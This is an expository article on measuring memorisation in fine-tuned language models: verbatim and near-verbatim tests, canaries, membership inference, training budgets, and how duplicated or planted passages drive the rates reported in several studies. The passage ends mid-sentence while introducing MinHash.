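# Why fine-tuned models built on the same base differ in how much they memorise their fine-tuning corpus

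## What memorisation of a fine-tuning corpus is and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers usually train one in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large, mixed collection of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. They then fine-tune it on a smaller collection, the fine-tuning corpus, to suit it to a domain or task, such as drafting patents or answering a company's email. Fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce passages of that corpus word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This is a problem when the passages are private or under copyright.

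Two models fine-tuned by a similar amount from the same base can differ by a factor of hundreds in how much of their corpora they reproduce. Proposed explanations include repeated passages in the corpus and differences in the training task. Testing these explanations requires knowing what each study counts as memorisation and how it measures the amount of fine-tuning.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

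A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the training text becomes more probable. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The training software takes a batch of *m* examples, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and makes one update, or step:

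$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_i,\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One pass through the whole corpus is called an epoch.

Perplexity is the average loss per token put back on a more readable scale. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_T)/T}$$

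where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first token, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on, all in natural logarithms.

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Training lowers a model's perplexity on the training text, but low perplexity is a poor sign of memorisation because predictable text has low perplexity whether or not the model has memorised it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, pointed out that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The same thing happens with whole corpora. Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, one each on scientific abstracts, articles about COVID-19 and patent claims.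 The patent model ended with a lower training loss than the COVID-19 model, 1.65 (a perplexity of about 5) against 2.6 (about 13), but the COVID-19 model copied far more from its corpus. Patent claims are easy to predict because they follow set formulas.

In principle, researchers can measure memorisation cleanly by training a model with and without a given passage and comparing how well each version predicts it. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation. Measuring it can take hundreds or thousands of training runs, so most studies of large models instead prompt the finished model and examine its output.

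### The verbatim test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. A string *s* is "extractable with *k* tokens of context" if the training data contains a *k*-token prefix *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step.

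In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) apply this definition to fine-tuned models. They fine-tune on a million sequences of 128 tokens. For each sequence, they give the model the first 50 tokens, have it generate the next 50 greedily, and call the sequence memorised if all 50 match the original. The memorisation rate is the share of tested sequences that are memorised.

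A scaled-down example, with four words in place of each 50 tokens, shows how the test behaves. Suppose the corpus contains "Send the signed form to Dr Okafor today". The tester supplies "Send the signed form", and two fine-tuned models assign these probabilities to the words that follow in the original:

| Next word in the training text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| to | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Dr | 0.60 | 0.45 |
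| Okafor | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| today | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Every probability in Model A's column is above one half, so greedy decoding picks the correct word at each step and the sequence counts as memorised. Model B gives "the" a probability of 0.50 after "to", just ahead of "Dr". Greedy decoding therefore picks "the", the output differs from the true ending, and the sequence counts as not memorised. But the probability of the whole true ending, which is the product of each column, is higher for Model B (0.39) than for Model A (0.30).

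This happens in real models too. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with a line from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation ended in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it failed the exact-match test, even though its probability was 0.1477 and that of the exact text was 0.1431. One remedy is to compute the probability of the true ending without generating any text, and count the sequence as memorised if that probability clears a threshold. This also separates cases that a yes-or-no test treats alike, since an ending with probability 0.5 appears about once in every two samples and one with probability 0.002 about once in every 500.

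Requiring a match of 50 tokens guards against counting lucky guesses as memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages that the open model OLMo 2 32B had trained on with similar passages it had not. When the ending to be matched was only 10 tokens long, the model reproduced the unseen passages about 24% as often as the trained ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having trained on it.

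### Looser kinds of copying

Exact matching doesn't count a passage as memorised if even one comma differs from the original. Near-verbatim tests accept a continuation that is close enough to the original. They measure closeness by the number of single-character or single-token edits between the two texts, or by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences the texts share. Borkar and colleagues applied a BLEU threshold of 0.75 to one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and counted 7.2% of sequences as memorised on a corpus of program code and 1.9% on a corpus of chatbot conversations, about three times as many as under exact matching. They had first removed duplicate sequences, so these percentages cannot be compared with rates for a full corpus.

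A test can also relax which text the output has to match. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines an output as memorised if a similarity function matches it to the ending of any training sequence, not just the one whose opening served as the prompt. This can double the measured rate of memorisation. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues found that, for passages that occurred about 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the true continuation and 32.6% matched some text anywhere in the data. The gap matters most in corpora whose documents resemble one another, because an output has more chances of matching one of them.

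Lee and colleagues dropped the prompt altogether. They let each of their fine-tuned models write 10,000 documents from nothing but a marker for the boundary between documents, then hunted for copying with a plagiarism detector. For each generated document, a search engine fetched the ten most similar training documents, and an alignment program looked for matching passages of three kinds:

- verbatim plagiarism, a shared string of at least 256 characters;
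- paraphrase plagiarism, the same content with synonyms or reordered words, which a trained classifier had to confirm and in which names and numbers had to agree;
- idea plagiarism, a passage that condenses or expands the core content of the original.

On test documents that the team built from the kind of data GPT-2 was trained on, the detector found 87% of verbatim cases and 78.5% of paraphrases, but only 30% of cases of copied ideas. Its verbatim threshold is about twice the length of a 50-token match. The resulting rate also has a different denominator from the memorisation rate. It is the share of *generated documents* that contain copied text, so a model that repeatedly produces one licence notice scores high even if the notice is a tiny part of the corpus.

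### Membership inference and canaries

Some measures detect an effect of training without requiring the model to reproduce any text. One is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to tell whether a given text was in its training data. Each text gets a score, often based on the loss, and the test is how well the scores separate training texts from unseen ones. This is usually summarised by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because a mediocre average can hide a group of texts that are very easy to identify, some work reports the share of training texts that the attack correctly identifies at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of unseen texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language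 Models* (2026) reports 83% at this threshold for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles.

A canary is an artificial record with a known secret, such as a random number, that the researcher plants in the corpus. After training, the researcher lists every value the secret could have had, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and looks up the rank of the true one:

canary exposure score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

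*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses four-digit codes, so there are 10,000 candidates. A code ranked first scores 13.29 bits, one ranked hundredth scores 6.64, and one ranked in the middle scores 1. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates (a nine-digit number ranked first scores about 30), so scores from different candidate sets are not comparable. Researchers call this score simply "exposure", which is different from the exposure count, the number of times the model trains on a passage.

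A model may not produce a secret even when it ranks that secret as the most probable candidate. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data. After training, that number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about fifteen times more probable than the runner-up. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, would still have missed it, because the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. A first digit's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the numbers that begin with it, and the numbers beginning with 0 were together more probable than the planted one.

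Different measures of memorisation can rank the same two models differently. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning corpus, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four models three times each. They then measured membership AUC and prompted each model with the text before every secret to check whether its greedy output contained the secret.

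| Model | Membership AUC | Secrets extracted, of 2,400 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.738 | 1,096 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.697 | 129 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.631 | 831 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.514 | 175 |

VaultGemma ranks second by AUC but last by extraction, which shows that a ranking can change with the measure used. A small but consistent rise in the probability of the training texts is enough to raise the AUC, whereas extraction requires the model to produce the right token at every step. The table compares four different base models, so it doesn't help explain why models built on the same base differ.

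### Settings that change a comparison

Even with the measure fixed, its settings can stretch or shrink the gap between two models. The decoding method is the most striking case. Lee and colleagues generated text from their fine-tuned models in several ways, including plain sampling, which draws each token from the model's full distribution, and top-*k* sampling, which draws only from the 40 most probable tokens. Adding up the three kinds of plagiarism from the fine-tuning corpus gives these totals for 10,000 documents per cell:

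| | Plain sampling | Top-*k* sampling |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 model | 175 | 1,079 |
| Patent model | 49 | 2 |

The COVID-19 model copied less than four times as often as the patent model under plain sampling, but more than 500 times as often under top-*k* sampling, with each model's weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues conjecture that cutting off improbable tokens makes a model more likely to produce memorised ones. That fits the COVID-19 model but not the patent model, which copied less often under top-*k* sampling.

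The decoding method matters much less when the prompt is a real prefix from the corpus. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations (100 in this case) and returns the most probable. The switch increased the memorised text found by just under 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 at most.

The length of the prefix matters more in the prompted test. When the same team tested a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 on a sample weighted towards repeated text, the model completed 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens. A twofold difference between two studies may therefore reflect only their prompts. A failed test is also weak evidence that the weights retain nothing of the passage, so recent studies that use 50-token prefixes, including Borkar and colleagues', give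 something closer to a lower bound than a total.

A model can also complete some passages in the fine-tuning corpus without having been fine-tuned on them. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 on passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the passages it got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. For fine-tuned models, the obvious control is the base model. Borkar and colleagues run the verbatim test on the base model too and discard every sequence it reproduces.

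Subtracting the base model's completion rate can change how two fine-tuned models compare. Suppose each completes 5% of its corpus, and the base model could already complete 4% of one corpus and 0.1% of the other. After subtraction, the equal rates become 1% and 4.9%, nearly a fivefold difference. The correction is incomplete, because a 50-token passage that the base model reproduced except for one comma still counts as memorised entirely during fine-tuning.

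### What a "similar budget" has to hold fixed

Studies often describe two models as fine-tuned "similarly" when they took about the same number of steps. Steps are only one part of a training budget. The others are the batch size, the number of tokens in each example, the size of the corpus, the number of passes over it, and the learning rate. All but the learning rate are tied together:

passes = steps × batch size × tokens per example ÷ corpus tokens

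Two fine-tuning runs can have the same number of steps and process the same number of tokens, yet differ in how many times they train on a given passage. For example, a run of 10,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and 128 tokens per example processes about 41 million tokens. That is ten passes over a corpus of 4.1 million tokens, but half a pass over one of 82 million. A passage that occurs three times in the corpus therefore has an exposure count of 30 in the first case and an expected count of 1.5 in the second.

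In Borkar and colleagues' set-up, for example, the corpus is a million sequences of 128 tokens, or 128 million tokens in total. On a single processor, their settings put 1,024 sequences in each step, so one pass takes about 977 steps. Noor and colleagues train for three passes, so a secret they planted 50 times can have an exposure count of up to 150.

It is harder to tell how many passes the models fine-tuned by Lee and colleagues made over their corpora. All three runs used a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training stopped according to a rule based on the gap between training and test loss, after 30,000 steps for the abstracts, 44,000 for the COVID-19 articles and 32,300 for the patents. The COVID-19 model took the most steps and copied the most, but it may have made fewer passes than the abstracts model, because the number of passes also depends on document length. If each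 step covered 1,024 tokens, and abstracts averaged 200 tokens and COVID-19 excerpts 600, then with a fifth of the documents held out for validation, the training sets would contain 40 million and 96 million tokens respectively. The abstracts model would have made 0.77 of a pass and the COVID-19 model 0.47.

The learning rate and the batch size also affect memorisation, but the formula doesn't include them. The update rule multiplies a passage's gradient by the learning rate η and divides it by the batch size *m*. A passage therefore determines the whole update when the batch size is 1, but contributes only about a thousandth of the average gradient in a batch of 1,024. Learning rates in these studies range from 0.00001 (Noor and colleagues) through 0.00005 (Borkar and colleagues) to 0.0001 (Lee and colleagues), so an exposure count of 10 is not the same treatment in each study.

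Models matched on performance can still differ in how much they memorise. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different training settings and planted the same kind of canary in each. The models differed markedly in how strongly they memorised it, and with one of the settings, nine insertions were enough for the researchers to extract the canary.

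## How far models from the same base have been found to differ

Lee and colleagues raised the question in 2023 with the three GPT-2 models introduced above. Their figures are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 is old and they did not use the standard verbatim test. In 2026, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on six corpora with identical settings, and memorisation rates again differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

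### Three GPT-2 models

Lee and colleagues chose scholarly and legal writing because plagiarism is least tolerated there. Their base model, GPT-2 small, has 124 million weights. The first corpus was 250,000 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, in fields from physics to economics. The second was 200,000 papers about COVID-19. Most of these papers were longer than 1,024 tokens, so the team kept only the first five paragraphs of each, starting from the introduction. The third was 277,947 patent claims. They held out a fifth of each corpus for testing.

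Besides plain and top-*k* sampling, the team tried top-*p* sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The table shows how many of the 10,000 documents for each model and method contained copying from the model's own fine-tuning corpus, according to the plagiarism detector. The counts are in the order verbatim / paraphrase / idea.

| Fine-tuning corpus | Plain sampling | Top-*k* | Top-*p* |
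|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 43 / 90 / 42 | 46 / 548 / 485 | 72 / 388 / 228 |
| Patent claims | 0 / 32 / 17 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| arXiv abstracts | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 |

The ratio of about 540 between the COVID-19 and patent models under top-*k* sampling is very imprecise because the patent model's count was only two. That count is compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 per 10,000 documents, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 150 to 4,500.

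The verbatim counts are more reliable, though they support a smaller ratio. When the team checked a sample of the detector's results by hand, its reports of verbatim copying were all correct, compared with 88% of those for paraphrases and 62% for ideas. Over all three decoding methods, the COVID-19 model copied verbatim in 161 of 30,000 documents and the other two models in none. A model that averages up to about three cases per 30,000 documents could still produce none in a sample of that size, so the COVID-19 model copied verbatim at least fifty times as often as the others.

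The paraphrase and idea cases are less clearly memorisation. In one idea case, the COVID-19 model listed symptoms such as fever, cough and headache, and the detector matched the passage to a paper with a similar list. In a corpus of 200,000 papers about one disease, almost any accurate sentence about its symptoms will resemble a sentence in some paper. Running the detector on COVID-19 papers from outside the corpus would show how many matches arise without copying.

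Lee and colleagues also compared the generated documents with OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's pretraining data. With top-*k* sampling, they found 332 cases of copying for the patent model, 201 for the COVID-19 model, 1 for the arXiv model and 135 for the unmodified GPT-2 small. Although the patent model copied far less from its fine-tuning corpus than the COVID-19 model did, it copied more from the pretraining data.

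Lee and colleagues considered the three models similar in dataset size and training duration, so they looked for an explanation in the texts and proposed two hypotheses. The first was that some content appears in both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning corpus, so the model is trained on it repeatedly and begins to memorise it. The second was that similar documents within the fine-tuning corpus over-expose the model to particular texts. For each hypothesis, they retrained on a filtered corpus, and copying generally fell.

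### How similar the budgets were

The three runs had the same learning rate and batch size, but they differed in length and in how well the models fitted their corpora.

| Fine-tuning corpus | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Gap as share of training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 30,000 | 2.48 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 14% |
| COVID-19 papers | 44,000 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 0.08 | 3% |
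| Patent claims | 32,300 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 0.22 | 13% |

The COVID-19 model took 36% more steps than the patent model and 47% more than the arXiv model. Although the batch size was 1, a step may cover several abstracts or only part of a paper. This is because the team trained with Max Woolf's software package *gpt-2-simple*. According to its documentation, a model does not detect where a document begins or ends within a larger text unless the user adds markers.

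The extra steps probably explain little of the difference in copying. For example, the COVID-19 model reproduced a copyright statement from the medical publisher BMJ, part of which Lee and colleagues found 588 times in the corpus. If a fifth of the copies were in the test set and the model made 0.47 of a pass, as in the earlier estimate, it trained on the statement about 220 times. Stopping after 32,300 steps, as the patent model did, would have reduced this only to about 160.

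The team's rule was to stop a run when the gap reached 20% of the training loss. None of the reported gaps is that large, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the runs ended when they did. A rule like this also doesn't equalise training budgets, because runs whose gaps grow slowly can continue for longer.

Researchers often take the gap as a sign of overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples better than new text of the same kind. By that standard the COVID-19 model was the least overfitted of the three, yet it copied the most. One reason this is possible is that the loss is an average over all tokens, so a small amount of memorised text barely changes it. Suppose the model had memorised a share *p* of its training text so well that the loss there fell to 0.1, and predicted the rest no better than unseen text, with a loss of 2.68. Its training loss would be

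$$2.68\,(1-p) + 0.1\,p$$

which equals the reported 2.60 when *p* is about 3%. The model could thus have memorised 3% of its training text, a great deal by the standards of these studies, with a gap of only 0.08.

The gap can miss even more memorisation if the same passages occur in both the training and test sets. If the split was random, a test passage with one other copy in the corpus has an 80% chance of that copy being in the training set. With two other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 96%. The BMJ statement would have had about 470 copies in the training set and 118 in the test set. When a model memorises such a passage, its loss falls on both sets, so the gap does not widen and the 3% limit above no longer applies.

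However, shared passages are unlikely to be the main reason for the small gap. If they made up a share *f* of both sets, with equal loss on each side, and the COVID-19 model overfitted everything else as much as the arXiv model did, the overall gap would be (1 − *f*) × 0.35. Shared passages would then have to make up 77% of both sets to bring the gap down to 0.08. The COVID-19 model more likely overfitted its ordinary text less, perhaps because it made fewer passes over it.

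In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on fictional documents mixed with ordinary web text, then tested them on held-out fictional documents that had no copies in the training set. The models learned to reproduce the documents they trained on but completed almost none of the held-out ones, and the loss on the held-out documents fell at first and then rose. A similar test would be useful for any corpus that might contain copies, because if a fine-tuned model completes many held-out passages that its base model could not, the training set probably contains copies of them.

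Even without shared passages, a model can memorise a lot while its perplexity on held-out text is still falling. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes and tested for memorisation after each pass. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before perplexity reached its lowest value. Stopping training when perplexity is lowest may therefore still leave a model that reproduces text from its fine-tuning corpus.

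### Six corpora under one budget

Borkar and colleagues avoided these uncertainties by fixing the amount of training in advance. Each run made one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens, with the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every corpus. With a single pass, a sequence's exposure count is the number of times it appears in the sample.

The six corpora were:

- FineWeb, general web pages;
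- PG-19, books from Project Gutenberg;
- OpenWebMath, web pages about mathematics;
- The Stack, program code;
- WildChat, conversations between people and ChatGPT;
- Enron, emails from the American energy company of that name.

The team fine-tuned three base models of similar size on each corpus and applied the 50-token verbatim test. These are the memorisation rates:

| Corpus | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
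|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
| The Stack | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% |
| Enron | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 306 | 135 | 128 |

For Pythia, these rates correspond to about 150 memorised sequences per million for FineWeb and about 45,900 per million for Enron. The rates varied far more between corpora than between base models. On any one corpus, the highest of the three models' rates was at most 3.2 times the lowest, and on The Stack, WildChat and Enron it was about 1.5 times the lowest.

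FineWeb, PG-19 and OpenWebMath rank in the same order by memorisation rate for all three models. The order of the other three corpora depends on the base model. Enron, for example, has the highest rate of all six corpora for Pythia but the lowest of these three for Qwen. A small difference between two of these corpora on one base model is therefore weak evidence that one kind of text is easier to memorise.

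Chance differences between runs are too small to matter here. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on The Stack three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The average rate was 3.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. They also retrained the model on five of the corpora after removing a random tenth of the data, which changed the rate by 7% or less. The rate of 3.97% in the table is only about 7% higher than 3.71%, but variation between seeds would not explain even that gap, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

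### What the rates include

The published tables label these results "deduplicated", but the rates themselves appear to include duplicates. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the full samples. They removed duplicates only afterwards, from the data for a classifier that predicts which sequences a model will memorise. Two other results in their paper confirm this reading:

- For Qwen, the near-verbatim rates quoted earlier (7.2% on The Stack and 1.9% on WildChat, after deduplication) imply exact-match rates of about 2.4% and 0.6%, well below the 3.97% and 4.60% in the table.
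- For Pythia, they sort the memorised sequences that remain after deduplication into groups. The groups for The Stack contain about 7,000 sequences in total, whereas 2.56% of a million is 25,600.

Counting duplicates affects how the corpora compare as well as the size of the rates. Qwen's rate is slightly higher on WildChat than on The Stack when duplicates are counted, but about four times higher on The Stack when they aren't.

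The rates probably also include some text that the base models could already complete. Borkar and colleagues excluded such text when they trained and tested their classifier, but they do not state that they excluded it from these rates. Their classifier results make it possible to check. They used the classifier to rank a second sample of a million sequences by risk, keeping the duplicates but leaving out whatever the base model could complete. For the top-ranked sequences they report precision, the share that the fine-tuned model memorised, and recall, the share of all memorised sequences that the top-ranked group contains. The memorisation rate for the whole sample follows from these:

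memorisation rate = share of the sample in the top group × precision ÷ recall

For Pythia on The Stack, the top 10% of sequences had a precision of 10.6% and a recall of 75.3%. The rate is therefore 0.10 × 0.106 ÷ 0.753, or 1.4%, not 2.56%. The same calculation works for every corpus except Enron, which was too small to supply a second sample.

| Corpus (Pythia 1.4B) | Published rate | Rate calculated for the second sample |
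|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 0.009% |
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 0.062% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| The Stack | 2.56% | 1.4% |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 3.9% |

The rates for code and mathematics fall by nearly half or more, while the rate for conversations hardly changes. The pattern is similar for Qwen and Llama. Both have a calculated rate of about 2.0% on The Stack, and their WildChat rates stay within a tenth of a percentage point of the published ones. The most likely explanation is that the base models could already complete much of the code and mathematics but few of the conversations. The two samples contain different sequences, so part of the change may have another cause.

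Excluding this text does not shrink the overall spread. Pythia's published rate is about 270 times higher on WildChat than on FineWeb, and its calculated rate is about 420 times higher.

### Settings with smaller differences

The gap between corpora narrows as models get larger. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three of the corpora. The memorisation rate rose roughly as *N*^0.83 on FineWeb, *N*^0.43 on The Stack and *N*^0.39 on WildChat, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore memorises about 6.8 times as much of FineWeb and 2.5 times as much of WildChat.

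The smallest Qwen model memorised about 4.2% of WildChat and 0.010% of FineWeb, a ratio of roughly 420. The largest memorised about 15% of WildChat and 0.18% of FineWeb, a ratio of roughly 85. These rates are calculated from precision and recall as before. With only five model sizes, the exponents are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals for FineWeb (0.74 to 0.92) and WildChat (0.15 to 0.63) do not overlap.

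Slack and Al Moubayed found much smaller differences between kinds of data. They averaged the memorisation rates of their datasets by task. For Pythia 12B, the averages were 17.7% for question answering, 22.5% for summarisation and 25.3% for following instructions. In all six models for which they give these averages, from 2.8 to 70 billion parameters, the highest was about 1.4 or 1.5 times the lowest.

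Several features of their set-up make a large ratio less likely. They trained models for up to eight passes over the data, so even a text with no duplicates could have an exposure count of eight. They tested endings of 20 tokens, which are easier to guess than endings of 50. Averaging over several datasets also hides extreme cases. The lowest average in any group was 9.7%, so no other rate for the same model could have been much more than ten times higher.

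## Exact copies and near-copies in the corpus

Of the six corpora Borkar and colleagues used, the emails, chatbot conversations and program code produced by far the most memorisation. All three contain a lot of repeated text, such as the headers and disclaimers of company emails. Researchers can directly test whether repetition is the cause by planting a passage a chosen number of times and checking whether the model memorises it.

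### Why copies add up

A training step on one text also changes how well the model predicts other texts. After a small step on a text *y*, the loss on a passage *x* changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(y)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, near zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they point in opposing directions. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, the gradients are identical and the loss on *x* falls.

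If *y* is unrelated to *x*, their gradients still align on grammar and common words, which helps the model with all text. They don't align on details peculiar to *x*, such as which name follows "Dr", so the updates from different texts largely cancel out on those details. A hundred updates of one unit each move the model 100 units if they all point in the same direction, but typically only about 10, the square root of 100, if their directions are random.

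Borkar and colleagues measured the effect of single steps like this on their base models. One of their examples is a Project Gutenberg notice that asks readers to check their country's copyright laws. One small step on the notice lowered its average loss per token from 0.147 to about 0.136, which raises the probability of the whole 50-token ending from about 0.06% to 0.11%. The gains shrink as the loss approaches zero, because the gradient shrinks.

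The verbatim test makes this gradual change look sudden. Suppose that at the hardest position in a passage, a wrong token is eight times as probable as the right one, and that each exposure halves this ratio. The two tokens are equally probable after three exposures, and the right one is more probable after four, so the passage goes from failing the test to passing it within a single exposure.

### Duplicates that occur naturally

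The early evidence came from pretraining data that already contained duplicates. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues grouped passages by how often they occurred and tested what share of each group the model completed. That share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, compared models trained on a web corpus before and after removing duplicates. When the models generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of the tokens from the model trained on the original corpus belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Deduplication reduced this to about 0.1%.

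Natural duplicates are a poor basis for measuring how much each copy contributes to memorisation. Texts that people copy often, such as licences and cookie notices, may be easier to learn for other reasons. Counts of exact duplicates are also too low, because they miss copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) examined the Pile, the dataset used to train the GPT-Neo models. Almost 30% of its duplicated sequences also had at least one version that differed by no more than four tokens. For 10% of the duplicated sequences, these altered versions were as numerous as the exact copies, so the true count was about double the recorded one.

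### Planted copies

Inserting passages deliberately avoids both problems. In some recent pretraining experiments, researchers train two versions of a model in the same way, but add book passages, biographies and test questions to the corpus of one. They choose at random which texts to insert and how often, so the number of copies doesn't depend on how easy a text is to learn.

Noor and colleagues planted 800 secrets in a fine-tuning corpus, alongside 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks. Each secret occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The table shows their extraction results for each number of copies, averaged over three runs.

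| Base model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The number of copies alone can make extraction rates differ more than a hundredfold between models with the same base. On Gemma-2, ten copies led to about 110 times as many extractions as one. On LLaMA, ten copies led to about 290 times as many as two, though the two-copy rate is based on a single success in 450 tests.

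The rise is much more abrupt than the log-linear trend. On LLaMA, going from five copies to ten added 48 percentage points, while going from 20 to 50 added only five. The mechanism would produce this pattern when secrets are all of a similar kind and become extractable at similar counts. Carlini and colleagues' passages were much more varied, so their thresholds would be more spread out and the average would rise more gradually.

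Each group in the table contains different secrets, so the secrets with many copies might have been easier to learn. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets at each of five frequencies. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten, 95% at 20 and 98% at 50. Because the secrets were the same each time, the number of copies caused the rise.

The effect of a given number of copies depends heavily on the base model and the training settings. LLaMA usually reproduced a secret planted ten times, while Gemma-3 almost never did. Two corpora that differ only in duplication could therefore lead to very different memorisation rates on one base model and nearly equal rates on another. In separate runs, Noor and colleagues used training settings chosen for each model's performance on its tasks. Gemma-3 then reproduced 94% of the secrets planted ten times,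 compared with 1.1% in the table, and 30% of those planted once, although the 30% figure varied widely between runs.

If the effects of repeated copies add up, then reducing the effect of each example should raise the number of copies needed for memorisation. Noor and colleagues tested this with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each example's gradient. On LLaMA, clipping cut extraction at ten copies from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at 50 copies the model still produced every secret. Gemma-2 showed a smaller shift of the same kind. On Gemma-3, clipping instead raised extraction at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

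The team also trained the models with differential privacy, which clips the gradients and adds random noise to them. None of the 9,600 extraction tests then succeeded, even at 50 copies. The method's formal guarantee protects a single training example and weakens with every copy, so only the experiment supports the result for 50 copies. The noise also lowered LLaMA's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47%, so extraction may have failed partly because the model learned less of everything.

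### How software finds near-duplicates

Many repeated texts are not exact copies. A form letter goes out with a different name each time, and a web page changes its date. To find such near-duplicates, software usually compares the *n*-grams of two texts, which are all the runs of *n* consecutive tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different *n*-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

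$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sentences "Please send the signed form to Dr Okafor today" and "Please send the signed form to Dr Mensah today" differ in one word out of nine. Counting words as tokens, each sentence has seven 3-grams. Two of these contain the name, so the sentences share five of nine distinct 3-grams, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.56. One different word lowers the similarity this much because it changes every *n*-gram that contains it.

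Computing this for every pair in a corpus of a million texts would take about 500 billion comparisons. A method called MinHash makes the job manageable:

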